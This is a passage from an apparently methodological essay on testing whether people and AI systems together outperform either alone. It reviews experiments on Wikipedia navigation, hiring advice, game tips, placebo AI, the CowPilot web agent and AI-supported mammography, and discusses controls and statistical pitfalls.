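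The rules also differed for models and people. Ziomek and colleagues showed their models at most 50 links per page. On the 29% of pages that had more, the program kept the 50 links with the shortest routes to the target. The models weren't told this, but on those pages they chose from a list with many of the worst links removed, while people saw every link. When the researchers instead kept one best link and filled the rest of the list at random, GPT-5 Mini did about as well as before on the easy and medium games, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53% to 33% on the medium ones. The researchers did not repeat this check for the three models they compared with people.

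Hickey and colleagues gave their models up to 200 or 500 links and did not let them return to a page. The models had 100 clicks to finish a game, while people had ten minutes. A model could therefore win after 80 clicks and raise its average, but a person who needed that many would probably run out of time and not be counted in the average.

Neither group of people is a good sample. The daily players chose to play and nobody knows how skilled they were, and the nine players reported their own results. With roughly 100 games each for the people and for GPT-4o, a real difference of ten points in success rate could easily have gone unnoticed. A third, even smaller comparison comes from Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues (2025), *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace*. One skilled player averaged 45 clicks over ten games and the best program averaged 155, but that program only compared article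 titles.

On easy games, then, people can't raise a current model's success rate and can at best save a few clicks. Harder games are more promising. Ziomek and colleagues sorted games by the length of the shortest route. Gemini 3.1, the best model they tested, succeeded in 96% of games with a shortest route of three or four clicks, 70% with five or six, and 29% with seven or eight. They had no human scores for these games, so we don't know whether people would succeed where the models fail. Newer models may also do better on the harder games.

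People might be able to help the models by noticing when they keep revisiting the same pages. Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited in 86% of the hard games. It won only 10% of those games but all of the others. A person watching it go back and forth between two articles would notice quickly, but code can also prevent this. When Ebrahimi and colleagues stopped their title-matching program from revisiting pages, its success rate rose from 30% to 100%. An experiment in which people get an AI out of loops might therefore find a large complementarity effect that one extra line of code would remove. It makes sense to add that line first, then test whether people can help with the remaining failures.

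For a task with many steps, the experimenter can fill in the table for whole games, counting a game as right if the player reaches the target within a set number of clicks. A team could exceed the ceiling from this table, because a person might get the AI out of a dead end and the AI might then finish the route. To help account for this, the experimenter can add a second table for single clicks, in which people and the AI choose a link from the same pages. A choice counts as right if it shortens the remaining route, which a program with a map of all the links can check.

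### Choosing cases and deciding whether to go on

The safest way to leave room for a gain is to choose a task where the person has relevant information that the AI lacks. The Wikipedia game offers very little of this, because everything that matters is on the public web and the models were trained on most of it. Shopping and travel tasks offer more, since the person may care more about a quiet hotel room than a cheap one, or know that the office lift is too small for the desk the AI has found. To score such a task objectively, an experimenter can give each participant a page of private facts and preferences and mark the final choice against it.

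The gap in information should also exist outside the experiment. Hemmer and colleagues withheld the house photographs from their AI, which was reasonable for testing their theory. But many current models can process photographs, so a company that found the same gain would do better to upload them. If users could easily type the facts only they have into the AI's instructions, the AI should also have those facts when it is tested alone.

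Questions that are too easy or too hard leave little or no room for a gain. If the AI scores 97%, even very good people can add at most 3 points. In Xu and colleagues' test, 11 of the questions on which the AI was least confident came from an expert-level exam. The AI and the people's majority answer were both wrong on all 11, so even a perfect choice between the two scored zero. The useful questions are those where the AI fails fairly often and people sometimes succeed.

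The experimenter should use one set of runs to select cases the AI gets wrong and another to measure the room for a gain. In a single run, the AI will get some cases wrong by chance and then get them right in the main study, which leaves less room than the first run showed. The experimenter should also report what share of ordinary cases the selected ones represent, because a gain of 8 points on the hardest tenth of cases is less than one point overall.

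Past results give a rough idea of how much of the room a team will gain, which depends on how well people tell good hints from bad. We can divide the complementarity effect by the room in the experiments above:

| Experiment | Room | Complementarity effect | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, no photograph | $42,995 | $2,985 | 7% |
| House prices, photograph | $61,970 | $15,071 | 24% |
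| Images, ordinary AI | 6.4 points | 1.9 points | 30% |
| Images, complementary AI | 24.8 points | 12.1 points | 49% |
| Xu and colleagues, best threshold method | 8.9 points | 0.4 points | 4% |

These are only five results, and in the last one a formula, rather than a person, chose between the answers. Still, they suggest planning for a gain of about a quarter of the available room for improvement, with half as the most one can reasonably hope for.

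Before the pilot, the experimenter should therefore write down a rule to drop the task if half the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the room is smaller than the smallest gain the main study could detect. If only the human is right in 2 of 100 pilot cases, the interval runs up to about 7%. The best plausible gain is then 3.5 points, so a study designed to detect 5 points isn't worth running. With 20 cases out of 200, the interval runs from about 7% to 15%, so the best plausible gain is 7.5 points and the experimenter can keep the task. But a quarter of the estimated 10 points is only 2.5, so the main study should be large enough to detect a gain of that size.

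A task is also unsuitable if people do no better than guessing on the cases the AI gets wrong and no other signal, such as their confidence, shows which of their answers are right. The best a person can do then is accept every hint. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, without ethical or legal reasons, a person should be involved at all in such a case.

An experimenter who still wants to study the task can look for harder cases or for private information that users really have. Weakening the AI would also leave room for a gain, but the gain would be over a weaker AI than the one people would use.

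## Choosing what the hint says and whether it can be ignored

Even when a task leaves plenty of room for a gain, the team may miss it because the hint tells people the wrong thing. The answer the AI would choose if it were acting alone may not be the best hint, because people may already know part of what that answer is based on, and in most settings they are free to ignore it. Researchers have therefore tried recommendations built around people's mistakes, general tips, menus that people have to choose from, and advice that takes into account that people may ignore it. The choice of hint affects both how well the team does and what the experiment can measure.

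### A recommended answer

In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) compared several ways of choosing which answer to recommend. Their paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describes a game in which participants decide whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which role the applicant wanted, but not the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E. The algorithm had the type but not the role. Participants could look at a chart of how role and type together determined who was good. The published proportions fit this pool:

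| Type | Engineering (2 applicants) | Sales (2 applicants) | Communications (1 applicant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both good | Both bad | Bad |
| B | Both good | Both good | Bad |
| C | Both good | Both good | Bad |
| D | Both good | Both good | Good |
| E | Both good | Both bad | Good |

The best rule based only on the role and the best rule based only on the type each get 19 of the 25 decisions right (76%), so neither side had an advantage.

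The *predictive* algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of a type, so it advised rejecting type A and hiring everyone else. It should make the same choices when it acts alone. The *complementary* algorithm ignored the Engineering applicants, on the assumption that people would hire them whatever it recommended, and recommended whatever was right for most of the others.

The two algorithms differ only on type E. Three of the five type-E applicants are good, so the predictive algorithm recommends hiring. But two of the good ones are engineers, and people need no help with engineers. Only one of the other three type-E applicants is good, so the complementary algorithm recommends rejecting.

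Someone who always follows the complementary algorithm gets 18 decisions right, compared with 19 for someone who always follows the predictive one. But someone who always hires engineers and follows the advice on everyone else gets 22 right with the complementary algorithm and 21 with the predictive one.

McLaughlin and Spiess also tested two algorithms that sometimes made no recommendation. Both made none on types B and C, where hiring for Engineering and Sales and rejecting for Communications is always correct. On type E, the *triage* algorithm gave the predictive advice and the *complementary triage* algorithm gave the complementary advice. About 240 people used each of the four algorithms, and about 120 received no hints.

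| Hint | Correct decisions | Share of recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

People did better with the predictive algorithm than alone, but they only reached 76%, the same as the algorithm's score alone. With each of the other three algorithms, people did significantly better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone. The complementarity effect was +5.6 points for the complementary algorithm.

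The AI-alone score was calculated, which is fine here because the pool and the rules were fixed, but it had to be the best algorithm's score. The complementary algorithm would have scored 72% on its own, and comparing the team with that would have inflated the effect to +9.6 points. Whenever an experimenter adapts the hints to people, the AI-alone score should still come from the policy that works best without people.

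People overruled the complementary algorithm more often than the predictive one and still did better with it, so a high rate of acceptance is a poor goal in itself. Complementary triage did not win, although in theory it should have, since a perfect reasoner would make only one mistake with it. When triage gives no hint, people have to decide for themselves, and people without hints scored well below the 76% they could have reached by considering only the role. They seem to have hired for each role about as often as its applicants were good, instead of always making the choice more likely to be right for that role.

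McLaughlin and Spiess excluded the roughly 35% of people who failed questions about the task, and explained the algorithm's rule next to every decision. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received hints got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The results were stronger among those who got them all right, and noisy and mostly not significant among the rest.

The designers also had the full chart, which a real company would not. For companies without it, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from the mistakes people make unaided. The simplest version of their rule applies to a group of cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the rule recommends hiring when most of the applicants people rejected were good, and rejecting when most of those they hired were bad. If neither is true, it makes no recommendation.

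Applied to the decisions of the group without hints, this cautious rule would not have produced the winning advice. Among type-E applicants, 53% of those people rejected were good, so the rule recommends hiring. Only 36% of those they hired were bad. I calculate from the paper's formula that the advice on type E would change only if the designer assumed that people were roughly four times as likely to follow a recommendation when their own choice was wrong as when it was right.

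The complementary algorithm therefore relied on a correct guess about when people would ignore it. In a less transparent task, an experimenter should test that guess in a pilot by showing people hints and recording which ones they overrule.

### A general tip

An AI that recommends an answer for every decision has to be available each time, whereas people can read a general tip once and use it throughout a task. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) tested such tips in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, using a game about running a kitchen.

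Players have to get four burgers chopped, cooked and plated in as few time steps as possible by giving each job to a chef, a sous-chef or a server. The chef takes 4 steps to cook a burger and 6 to plate one, while the server takes 12 to cook one and 1 to plate it. Players discover these speeds only by assigning the jobs. Sometimes it is better to leave a worker idle than to give them a job they do slowly.

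To find a tip, the researchers first trained a program to play well and used it to estimate Q\*(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. They then took the recorded games of the weakest quarter of earlier players and scored each candidate tip:

score = sum of [Q\*(s, action under the tip) − Q\*(s, action the player took)]

The sum runs over the decisions in those games, and the two actions differ only where the tip applies. A high score means the tip would correct serious mistakes, which need not be the most common ones. The method assumes that players who follow the tip will meet much the same situations later in the game as they did before they had it.

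New players then saw this tip, no tip, the tip that had received the most votes from earlier players (about 28%), or a "naive" tip that copied frequent actions of the best policy without regard to how much they mattered. In one version of the game, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the other, 1,011 people played two such rounds and then four without the chef. These are the average numbers of steps in the final round:

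| Source of the tip | Tip with full staff | Steps | Tip without the chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
| Naive | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |
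| Best possible play | – | 20 | – | 34 |

The algorithm's tip saved less than one step on average, though the paper's main text gives a slightly better result of 22.5 steps for the fully staffed game. In both versions of the game, people who saw the tip outperformed each of the other three groups by a statistically significant margin. The tip made more difference to how many people played perfectly. Without the chef, 19% of those who saw it played perfectly in the final round, against less than 1% in every other group. With full staff, 35% of those who saw it did, against 24–29% in the other groups.

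Many players at first ignored the hint "Server should cook twice", which looks like bad advice because the server is the slowest cook. Some later wrote that they tried it only after their own plan had failed. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, so a single-round experiment would have missed much of this change.

More people followed the earlier players' tip, "Server should cook once", but people who had seen no tip did the same thing about as often. An experimenter therefore has to measure how often the control group does what the tip recommends without seeing it, because only the excess over that rate can be an effect of the tip.

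Players also picked up rules nobody had shown them. In the game without the chef, people with the algorithm's tip were more likely than the control group to have the server chop only once and the sous-chef plate twice, both part of the best plan. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that players combined the tip with their own experience. That is plausible, but part of the effect may be mechanical, since a server busy cooking two burgers has less time to chop.

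The experiment had no AI-alone condition, but the game has a known best score, which no player or team can beat because nothing in the game is random. In both versions, players with the algorithm's tip still took about three more steps than perfect play requires. If the AI alone plays perfectly, complementarity is impossible, so the experiment tests augmentation.

A tip also makes misuse harder to measure. A recommended answer is right or wrong in each case, but a tip such as "Server should cook twice" applies to a whole game, and players can follow it at a good or a bad moment. When there was no chef, the naive tip was part of the best plan, yet people who saw it did worse than people with no tip. The journal version, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025), points out that following even a correct tip can lower performance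 if people don't adjust their other decisions.

### A menu people have to choose from

Straitouri and colleagues did not let players ignore the hint. In their game, a wildfire spreads over a map of 100 tiles, and at each step the player puts out one burning tile. The program lets the player choose from only some of the burning tiles and fades out the rest.

The menu comes from an AI trained to play the game alone. In each situation it gives every possible action a score, which the program rescales so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0. An action a is on the menu if

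q(a) + W ≥ q(best) − ε

where q is the rescaled score, W is a small random boost, typically around 0.01, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter sets. Suppose four tiles have scores of 1, 0.93, 0.6 and 0. Leaving the boost aside, the menu contains the first two tiles at ε = 0.1, the first three at ε = 0.5 and all four at ε = 1. At ε = 0 only the best tile remains, so the AI in effect plays alone. At ε = 1 the person plays without help. The random boost makes results change gradually with ε, which lets a search algorithm learn about one setting from its neighbours.

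In the 2011 web game, ε limited how much a user could lose over the whole task. Here it only compares scores within one situation, and the rescaling can distort that comparison. If all the tiles are almost equally good, rescaling magnifies the tiny differences between them, and a low ε may needlessly remove good options. If one tile is far worse than the others, the others all end up close to 1 and stay on the menu.

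The researchers recruited 1,600 people to play ten games each, which allowed 400 games at each of 40 values of ε. At the best value, roughly 0.08 to 0.12, the team's reward was 29.65% higher than that of people alone and 2.31% higher than that of the AI alone. The reward counts tiles that catch fire, so these percentages are reductions in losses. If people alone lose 100 tiles over several games, the AI alone loses about 72 and the team about 70. The AI therefore accounts for about 28 of the 30 tiles saved, and the person adds the other two.

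With a menu of this kind, the settings range from AI alone to human alone, so the best setting can't be worse on average than either. That is useful in a product, but it means that a good team score isn't evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. Players can't choose a tile outside the menu, even if they think every option is wrong, so they can't correct the AI when it leaves out the best tile. The result may not carry over to hints that people can ignore, such as the highlighted words in the 2011 game.

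The 2.31% also needs confirmation. The researchers chose the best range of ε after seeing the results, then used the same games to test whether it beat the AI (p = 0.01). With 40 settings to choose from, the best-scoring one would probably beat the AI by chance even if none was better. According to the appendix, the researchers had expected the best values to lie between 0 and 0.3, based on simulated players modelled on a pilot with 30 volunteers. That gave them a reason to look there, but the paper reports no new games at the chosen setting.

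Several neighbouring values of ε also did well, so the gain is less likely to be pure luck, but a gain this small could easily shrink or disappear in a new sample. The simplest check would be to fix ε at 0.1 and run a new batch of games against the AI, which would need no statistical correction.

### Advice that allows for being ignored

In many jobs people have to remain free to reject a machine's recommendations, and they often reject them. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. The paper argues that an algorithm should take such refusals into account when it chooses what to recommend.

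In their model, the person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise falls back on habit. The value of recommending action a in state s is then

θ Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) Q(s, habit)

where Q includes the chance that the person will also ignore advice later on. Standard methods for finding the best policy can solve this version of the problem too.

An example from the paper has two decisions. Suppose a doctor chooses between a familiar treatment and a new one, then chooses the follow-up care. The familiar treatment leads to a return of 0.50. The new treatment with the right follow-up is slightly better, at 0.55. But the doctor has no experience with it, and the follow-up they would choose by habit leads to −0.45. An algorithm that expects full obedience recommends the new treatment. If the doctor follows each piece of advice half the time, this happens:

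| First decision | Second decision | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar treatment, by habit | Right follow-up | 50% | 0.50 |
| New treatment, as advised | Right follow-up, as advised | 25% | 0.55 |
| New treatment, as advised | Wrong follow-up, by habit | 25% | −0.45 |

The average return is 0.275, about half of what the doctor gets without any advice. The advice is the best possible decision at each step, but it leads the doctor into a situation they handle badly. In this example, recommending the new treatment is better than recommending the familiar one only if the doctor follows advice more than 95% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in other examples the loss from ignoring how often people follow advice can be arbitrarily large.

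The same could happen in web navigation. A program may send someone to an obscure page because that page has an excellent link. If the person then ignores the next hint, they might have been better off on a general page with many obvious links.

Following the advice only some of the time can also help. If the doctor's habitual follow-up to the new treatment were worth 1.55 instead of −0.45, following the advice half the time would yield 0.775, more than the doctor's habit alone (0.50) or always following the advice (0.55). The advice would lead the doctor to try the new treatment, and the doctor would then choose a better follow-up than the algorithm recommends. But this requires the algorithm's follow-up advice to be wrong. In this model, complementarity is impossible if either the algorithm's policy or the person's habit is already optimal.

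The model's main weakness is that it treats refusals as random and unrelated to whether the advice is good. In the hiring game, the gain came from people correctly overruling the algorithm on engineers, which they did much of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss an extension in which θ varies by situation. This is more realistic, but it requires the experimenter to estimate many more numbers from the pilot.

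*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) applies a similar idea to chess. If a player can get only one hint, the best hint is the move with the highest expected result given how that player will continue. A chess engine picks the move that is best if perfect play follows. A sacrifice that wins for the engine may lose for a beginner who can't find the next five moves. The study compares the two kinds of hint on simulated players, which are models trained on human games.

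Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also tested their method only in simulations. The closest evidence from real workers in their review is a study by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses. An algorithm recommended a box size for each order, and workers sometimes chose a different box. When the researchers changed the recommendations for orders where they expected a refusal, refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. This supports designing advice around refusals, but it does not show whether the workers added anything to the algorithm.

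A proper test would give some people hints from the AI's best policy and others the adjusted hints, and compare both groups with people alone and with the AI alone following its best policy. The pilot would have to measure what people do in each situation without advice and how often they accept advice when it is given. If people do better with the adjusted hints, the experimenter can check whether they accepted more of them or got into less trouble after refusing them.

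### Matching the records to the hint

For web navigation, a single recommended link makes misuse easiest to detect, because at each step the person either takes the link or doesn't. A compulsory menu may produce a better team score, provided the experimenter tunes it on separate data, but it hides whether people would have rejected the AI's advice. Each kind of hint permits different mistakes and so needs different records:

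| Kind of hint | What the person still controls | Misuse it permits | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended answer | Whether to accept it | Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones | The recommendation or its absence, the final choice, and the person's own choice without the hint where possible |
| General tip | When and how to apply it | Ignoring it, applying it at the wrong moment, or failing to adjust other steps | Every action, and how often people without the tip do the same thing |
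| Compulsory menu | Which option to take | Picking a poor option from the menu | The options on and off the menu, the AI's scores, the value of ε and the choice |
| Advice adjusted for refusals | Whether to follow it at each step | Following one step, then falling back on a habit that no longer fits | The advice and the AI's own best action at each step, whether the person followed, and what people do there without advice |

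## The conditions to run and the controls that are often missing

After choosing the task, the AI and the hint, the experimenter needs to score the human alone, the AI alone and the team under conditions that differ only in who makes the decisions. All three have to attempt the same task instances with the same information, action limit, scoring rule and rule for ending an attempt. Otherwise, the effect of different rules on the scores could be mistaken for a difference in skill.

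In the Wikipedia game, this means people, the program and people with hints all start from the same pages, can click the same links and have the same click limit. A player who gives up should get the same score as one who runs out of clicks. Hickey and colleagues' comparison did not fully meet these conditions because it limited the models' clicks but the people's time.

The limit on actions and the scoring rule can even decide who wins. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, compared AI agents working alone with agents working alongside a person, whom a language model simulated in some of the tests. Each attempt had a maximum number of steps, and the researchers rated the quality of only those results that arrived in time. These are the figures for planning a trip with GPT-4o:

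| | Plans finished | Quality of finished plans | Quality if unfinished plans count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.516 |
| AI with simulated person | 74.5% | 0.641 | 0.478 |

The team made better plans but finished fewer of them, partly because of poor communication. It comes out ahead if we ignore unfinished plans and behind if we count them as failures, as a traveller left without a plan probably would. Either rule is defensible, but the experimenter has to choose one before seeing the results.

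The simulated person also had information that the AI working alone did not get. In the tests with real users, people rated the team's travel plans above the AI's 86% of the time. But nobody planned a trip without the AI, so the tests can't show whether the team also does better than people working alone.

The experimenter also has to test the AI alone at its best available setting. In the example from the start, people scored 70%, the team 78% and the AI 80%. Suppose the experimenter had tested the AI alone with a careless prompt and no chance to retry after an error, and it had scored 74%. The complementarity effect would have been +4 points instead of −2, even though the participants made the same decisions.

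The AI's best setting includes the prompt, the tools, the number of retries, any check for loops and any threshold for raising an alarm. The experimenter should choose these on pilot cases and then average the AI's score over several runs, since reporting only its luckiest run would unfairly favor the AI. The software version matters too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program for reading mammograms. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%.

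If users could easily get a better AI than the one that gives the hints, the experimenter should also report the better AI's score. People may outperform the AI that gives them hints and still do worse than the better AI would alone.

### Controls that rule out other explanations

The three conditions can establish that a team did better than either party alone. They can't establish why, and some of the possible reasons have little to do with people and AI pooling what they know. Each of these controls tests one such reason:

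| Control | How to run it | Rival explanation | Needs more participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo hints | People see hints that look real but carry no information from the AI | Highlighting or the belief in AI help raises scores | Yes |
| Always following the hint | A program takes every hint | The hints explain the whole score and the person adds nothing | No |
| Mechanical combination | A fixed rule combines answers that people and the AI gave separately | Two separate answers are enough, without any interaction | No |
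| Advice from a second person | People see another person's choices in the same format | Any second opinion would help as much | Yes |
| Equal time | People alone get as much time and as many looks as the team | Extra effort explains the gain | Only if the team's time is not limited from the start |

Two of the five need no extra participants, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

### Placebo hints

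Besides passing on the AI's advice, highlighting a link draws the eye to it and lets people know that an AI is helping them. Knowing this may make them more confident or more attentive, which resembles the placebo effect in medicine.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a placebo effect in two experiments with 369 and 100 people. Participants solved word puzzles, sometimes believing that an AI was helping them, although there was no AI. This belief made them expect to do better, and afterwards they still thought they had. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but that may only be because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

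A later experiment, in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), measured the effect on performance more directly. Participants saw a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second and were asked which of two letters it was. Each of the 64 participants did 200 rounds with a supposed AI switched on and 200 with it off. The researchers told them that the AI adjusted the pace to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers, but the pace was random throughout.

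With the sham AI on, people were right 90.07% of the time and took 604 milliseconds on average. With it off, they were right 89.35% of the time and took 611 milliseconds. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. Practice made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second half, about three times as much as the sham did. People's own estimates were 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without, a much larger gap.

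Half of the participants had read that the AI made people worse at the task, and this made no clear difference to their scores. It is also unclear whether belief caused the improvement. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the improvement was no smaller among those who had not.

Other results are mixed. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse and told them in some rounds that it was AI-assisted. They also staged a small error while the mouse "connected" to its AI. The students expected to do better with the AI mouse, but they were no faster or more accurate with it and didn't find it easier to use. With so few participants, the study would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

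So merely believing that an AI is helping probably adds little to people's objective scores, at least in simple tasks. This belief is unlikely to explain a gain as large as the 36% for "marriage" in the 2011 web game, but it could explain a gain of 1%. It is also a serious problem for studies that only ask people how well they did.

None of these shams pointed at anything on the screen, so they don't test the effect of highlighting. To test that, a web experiment needs false highlights that match the real ones in number, appearance and timing. Highlighting links at random is the obvious method, but it can make people perform worse than they would alone. If people find 2.0 pages alone, 1.8 with random highlights and 2.6 with real hints, the hints beat the placebo by 0.8 pages, but 0.2 of that difference comes from the placebo's harm. The experiment therefore still needs the human-alone condition.

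A useful variant highlights the links that the AI would recommend for a *different* target. This is an imperfect placebo, because the AI may favour links that are useful for almost any target. But if real hints do no better than these, the AI's knowledge of the current target isn't helping.

Sham controls are possible even in a hospital. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested software that raises an alert when it detects a growth in the bowel. The researchers randomly assigned patients to the real system or a sham one. An observer, the only person who could see the system's screen, reported the alerts to the doctor, who did not know which system was running. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 34% of 484 patients with the real system and 28% of 478 with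 the sham.

That is a relative gain of about 23%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) pooled 48 trials that compared such systems with standard colonoscopy, and the three systems with the best evidence had gains of 15% to 26%. The comparison is rough because the systems differ, but it suggests that placebo effects account for little of the benefit. These trials can only test augmentation, since the software can't perform a colonoscopy by itself.

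### What the person and the interaction add

If each hint is a single link from the AI's best policy, a program that always follows the hints is the same as the AI alone. With other kinds of hints, the program is a separate condition. It can pick a menu option at random or click a random highlighted word. It has to play each game from the beginning, because every click changes which pages and hints come next. The 2011 web game had neither this control nor placebo hints.

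If the team scores no higher than this program, people lost at least as much by departing from the hints as they gained. People may instead hardly use the AI, as in the diagnosis trial where physicians with GPT-4 scored far below the model alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, draws the lesson that researchers should measure clinicians with and without AI instead of relying on the model's accuracy. They should, but they also need the model's own score to see how much of its help the clinicians left unused.

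A mechanical combination tests whether people need to see the hint. People and the AI answer the same cases separately, and a rule fixed in the pilot combines their answers, for example by averaging two price estimates. If the rule does as well as people working with hints, a company could combine the answers this way without asking people to weigh the AI's advice. For web navigation, the person and the AI can each choose a link on every page without seeing the other's choice. The program then follows the person's choice unless the AI rates its own link higher than the person's by a set margin.

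To test whether any second opinion would help as much as the machine's, the experimenter can record which links unaided players choose and show these to new players as hints. In Bastani and colleagues' kitchen game, the tip from earlier players served as a similar control. It made almost no difference, so the benefit of the algorithm's tip came from its content. Both kinds of advice should carry the same label, since people may treat advice differently if they think a machine produced it.

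Extra time is the simplest rival explanation for an improvement with hints, and it is easy to forget. In Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment, the team's answer was also the person's second attempt. A control group that answers twice without hints would show how much a second attempt helps. In navigation, the experimenter can give everyone the same time limit and record how much of it they use. If hints make people faster but not better, that is worth reporting as a saving of time.

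### CowPilot, a web agent that people can overrule

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested people alone, AI alone and the two working together on realistic web tasks. CowPilot is a browser extension in which a language model carries out a task such as finding a particular forum post. Before each step, it highlights the button or field it is about to use and explains why. If the person does nothing for five seconds, it goes ahead. The person can also stop it, take some steps by hand and then let it continue.

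With hints, usually nothing happens until the person acts. Here, a person who does nothing gets exactly the AI's own result, so the AI-alone condition also serves as the "always follow" control.

The researchers used 27 tasks from WebArena, a collection of test tasks on self-hosted websites, and three of them took the part of the user. They tried two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 8B:

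| Condition | Success rate | Steps by the AI | Steps by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | – |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | – |
| Human alone | 89% | – | 9.93 |
| Team with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Team with Llama 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |

The team with GPT-4o succeeded about twice as often as GPT-4o alone, so people clearly added something. They often stepped in when the AI kept repeating an invalid action or clicked something obviously wrong, such as "Customers" when it was looking for an order. The complementarity effect is +6 points with GPT-4o but −8 points with Llama, so people would have done better without Llama.

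But both differences from people alone could easily be due to chance. If all three researchers did every task in every condition, each condition had 81 attempts, and the success rates correspond to 77 successes for the GPT-4o team, 72 for people alone and 66 for the Llama team. The GPT-4o team's lead of five successes gives z ≈ 1.45 (p ≈ 0.15), and the Llama team's deficit of six gives z ≈ −1.33. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 in either direction.

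Matching the attempts task by task would not make the difference statistically significant. In the best case for the team, it succeeded in every attempt where people alone did and in five more, which would give p = 0.06.

The same three people also saw the same 27 tasks repeatedly. Each of them could have done a task once alone and once with each model, and also watched each model try it alone. By the last attempt they would know where the right menu was and perhaps the answer too. This knowledge would have raised the score for whichever attempts came last, the team's or the human-alone ones. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have caused bias but don't say what the order was.

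The scoring may also be biased. The AI marked its own attempts as successes or failures, and the users, who had built the system and knew which condition they were in, could overrule the mark. Even honest people are likely to be a little generous in unclear cases, so someone who doesn't know the condition should mark the final results.

Having GPT-4o try each task alone and a person redo the ones it fails might have worked about as well as the team. If people succeed on 89% of those, the overall success rate would be 48 + 0.52 × 89 ≈ 94%, compared with the team's 95%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the person spots every failure and that the tasks GPT-4o fails are no harder for people than the rest. The case-by-case results would show how optimistic it is. The person would also have to take about five steps per task on average, rather than 1.14 with CowPilot, so saving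 effort may be the better argument for working together.

Even the saving in effort is uncertain, because the person has to keep watching. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) report that when 20 people later used CowPilot on ten standard tasks, a task took 117 seconds on average, 93 for the AI's steps and 24 for the person's. But they didn't time anyone doing the tasks without the AI. If people could finish in 90 seconds by themselves, using CowPilot would take them longer, even though they would click less.

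Much stronger models have also replaced GPT-4o since the experiment. If an AI succeeded on more than 95% of these tasks by itself, the team's score of 95% would be lower than the AI's, which is a negative complementarity effect. Better hints might raise the team's score too, but by at most five percentage points.

Guo and colleagues used the records from those 20 people to build PlowPilot, a successor to CowPilot. They trained a model to predict when a user would want to step in, so that the agent asks for input only at those moments. Sixteen people then used PlowPilot and answered six questions, including whether they felt in control and whether the agent acted as they wanted. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than the earlier ratings of CowPilot.

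This is no evidence for or against complementarity, because the study did not compare how many tasks people completed. People did report whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, but that is an opinion. In the letter experiment, people believed that a non-existent AI had helped them far more than their scores could justify.

The ratings also came from two largely different groups. Twelve of the sixteen PlowPilot users had never tried CowPilot, and nobody randomly assigned people to the two systems.

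Guo and colleagues attribute the higher ratings entirely to predicting when people want to intervene, since the underlying agent was the same. But people may just prefer fewer interruptions. A placebo version that asks for input equally often, but at random moments, would separate the two explanations. This control is sensible here because the predictions were not very good. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as always predicting that no one will intervene, although that rule misses every intervention.

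### Breast cancer screening with and without AI

The strongest test of augmentation comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). The rest were diagnosed between screenings or within two years. Both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the gain did not come from more false alarms.

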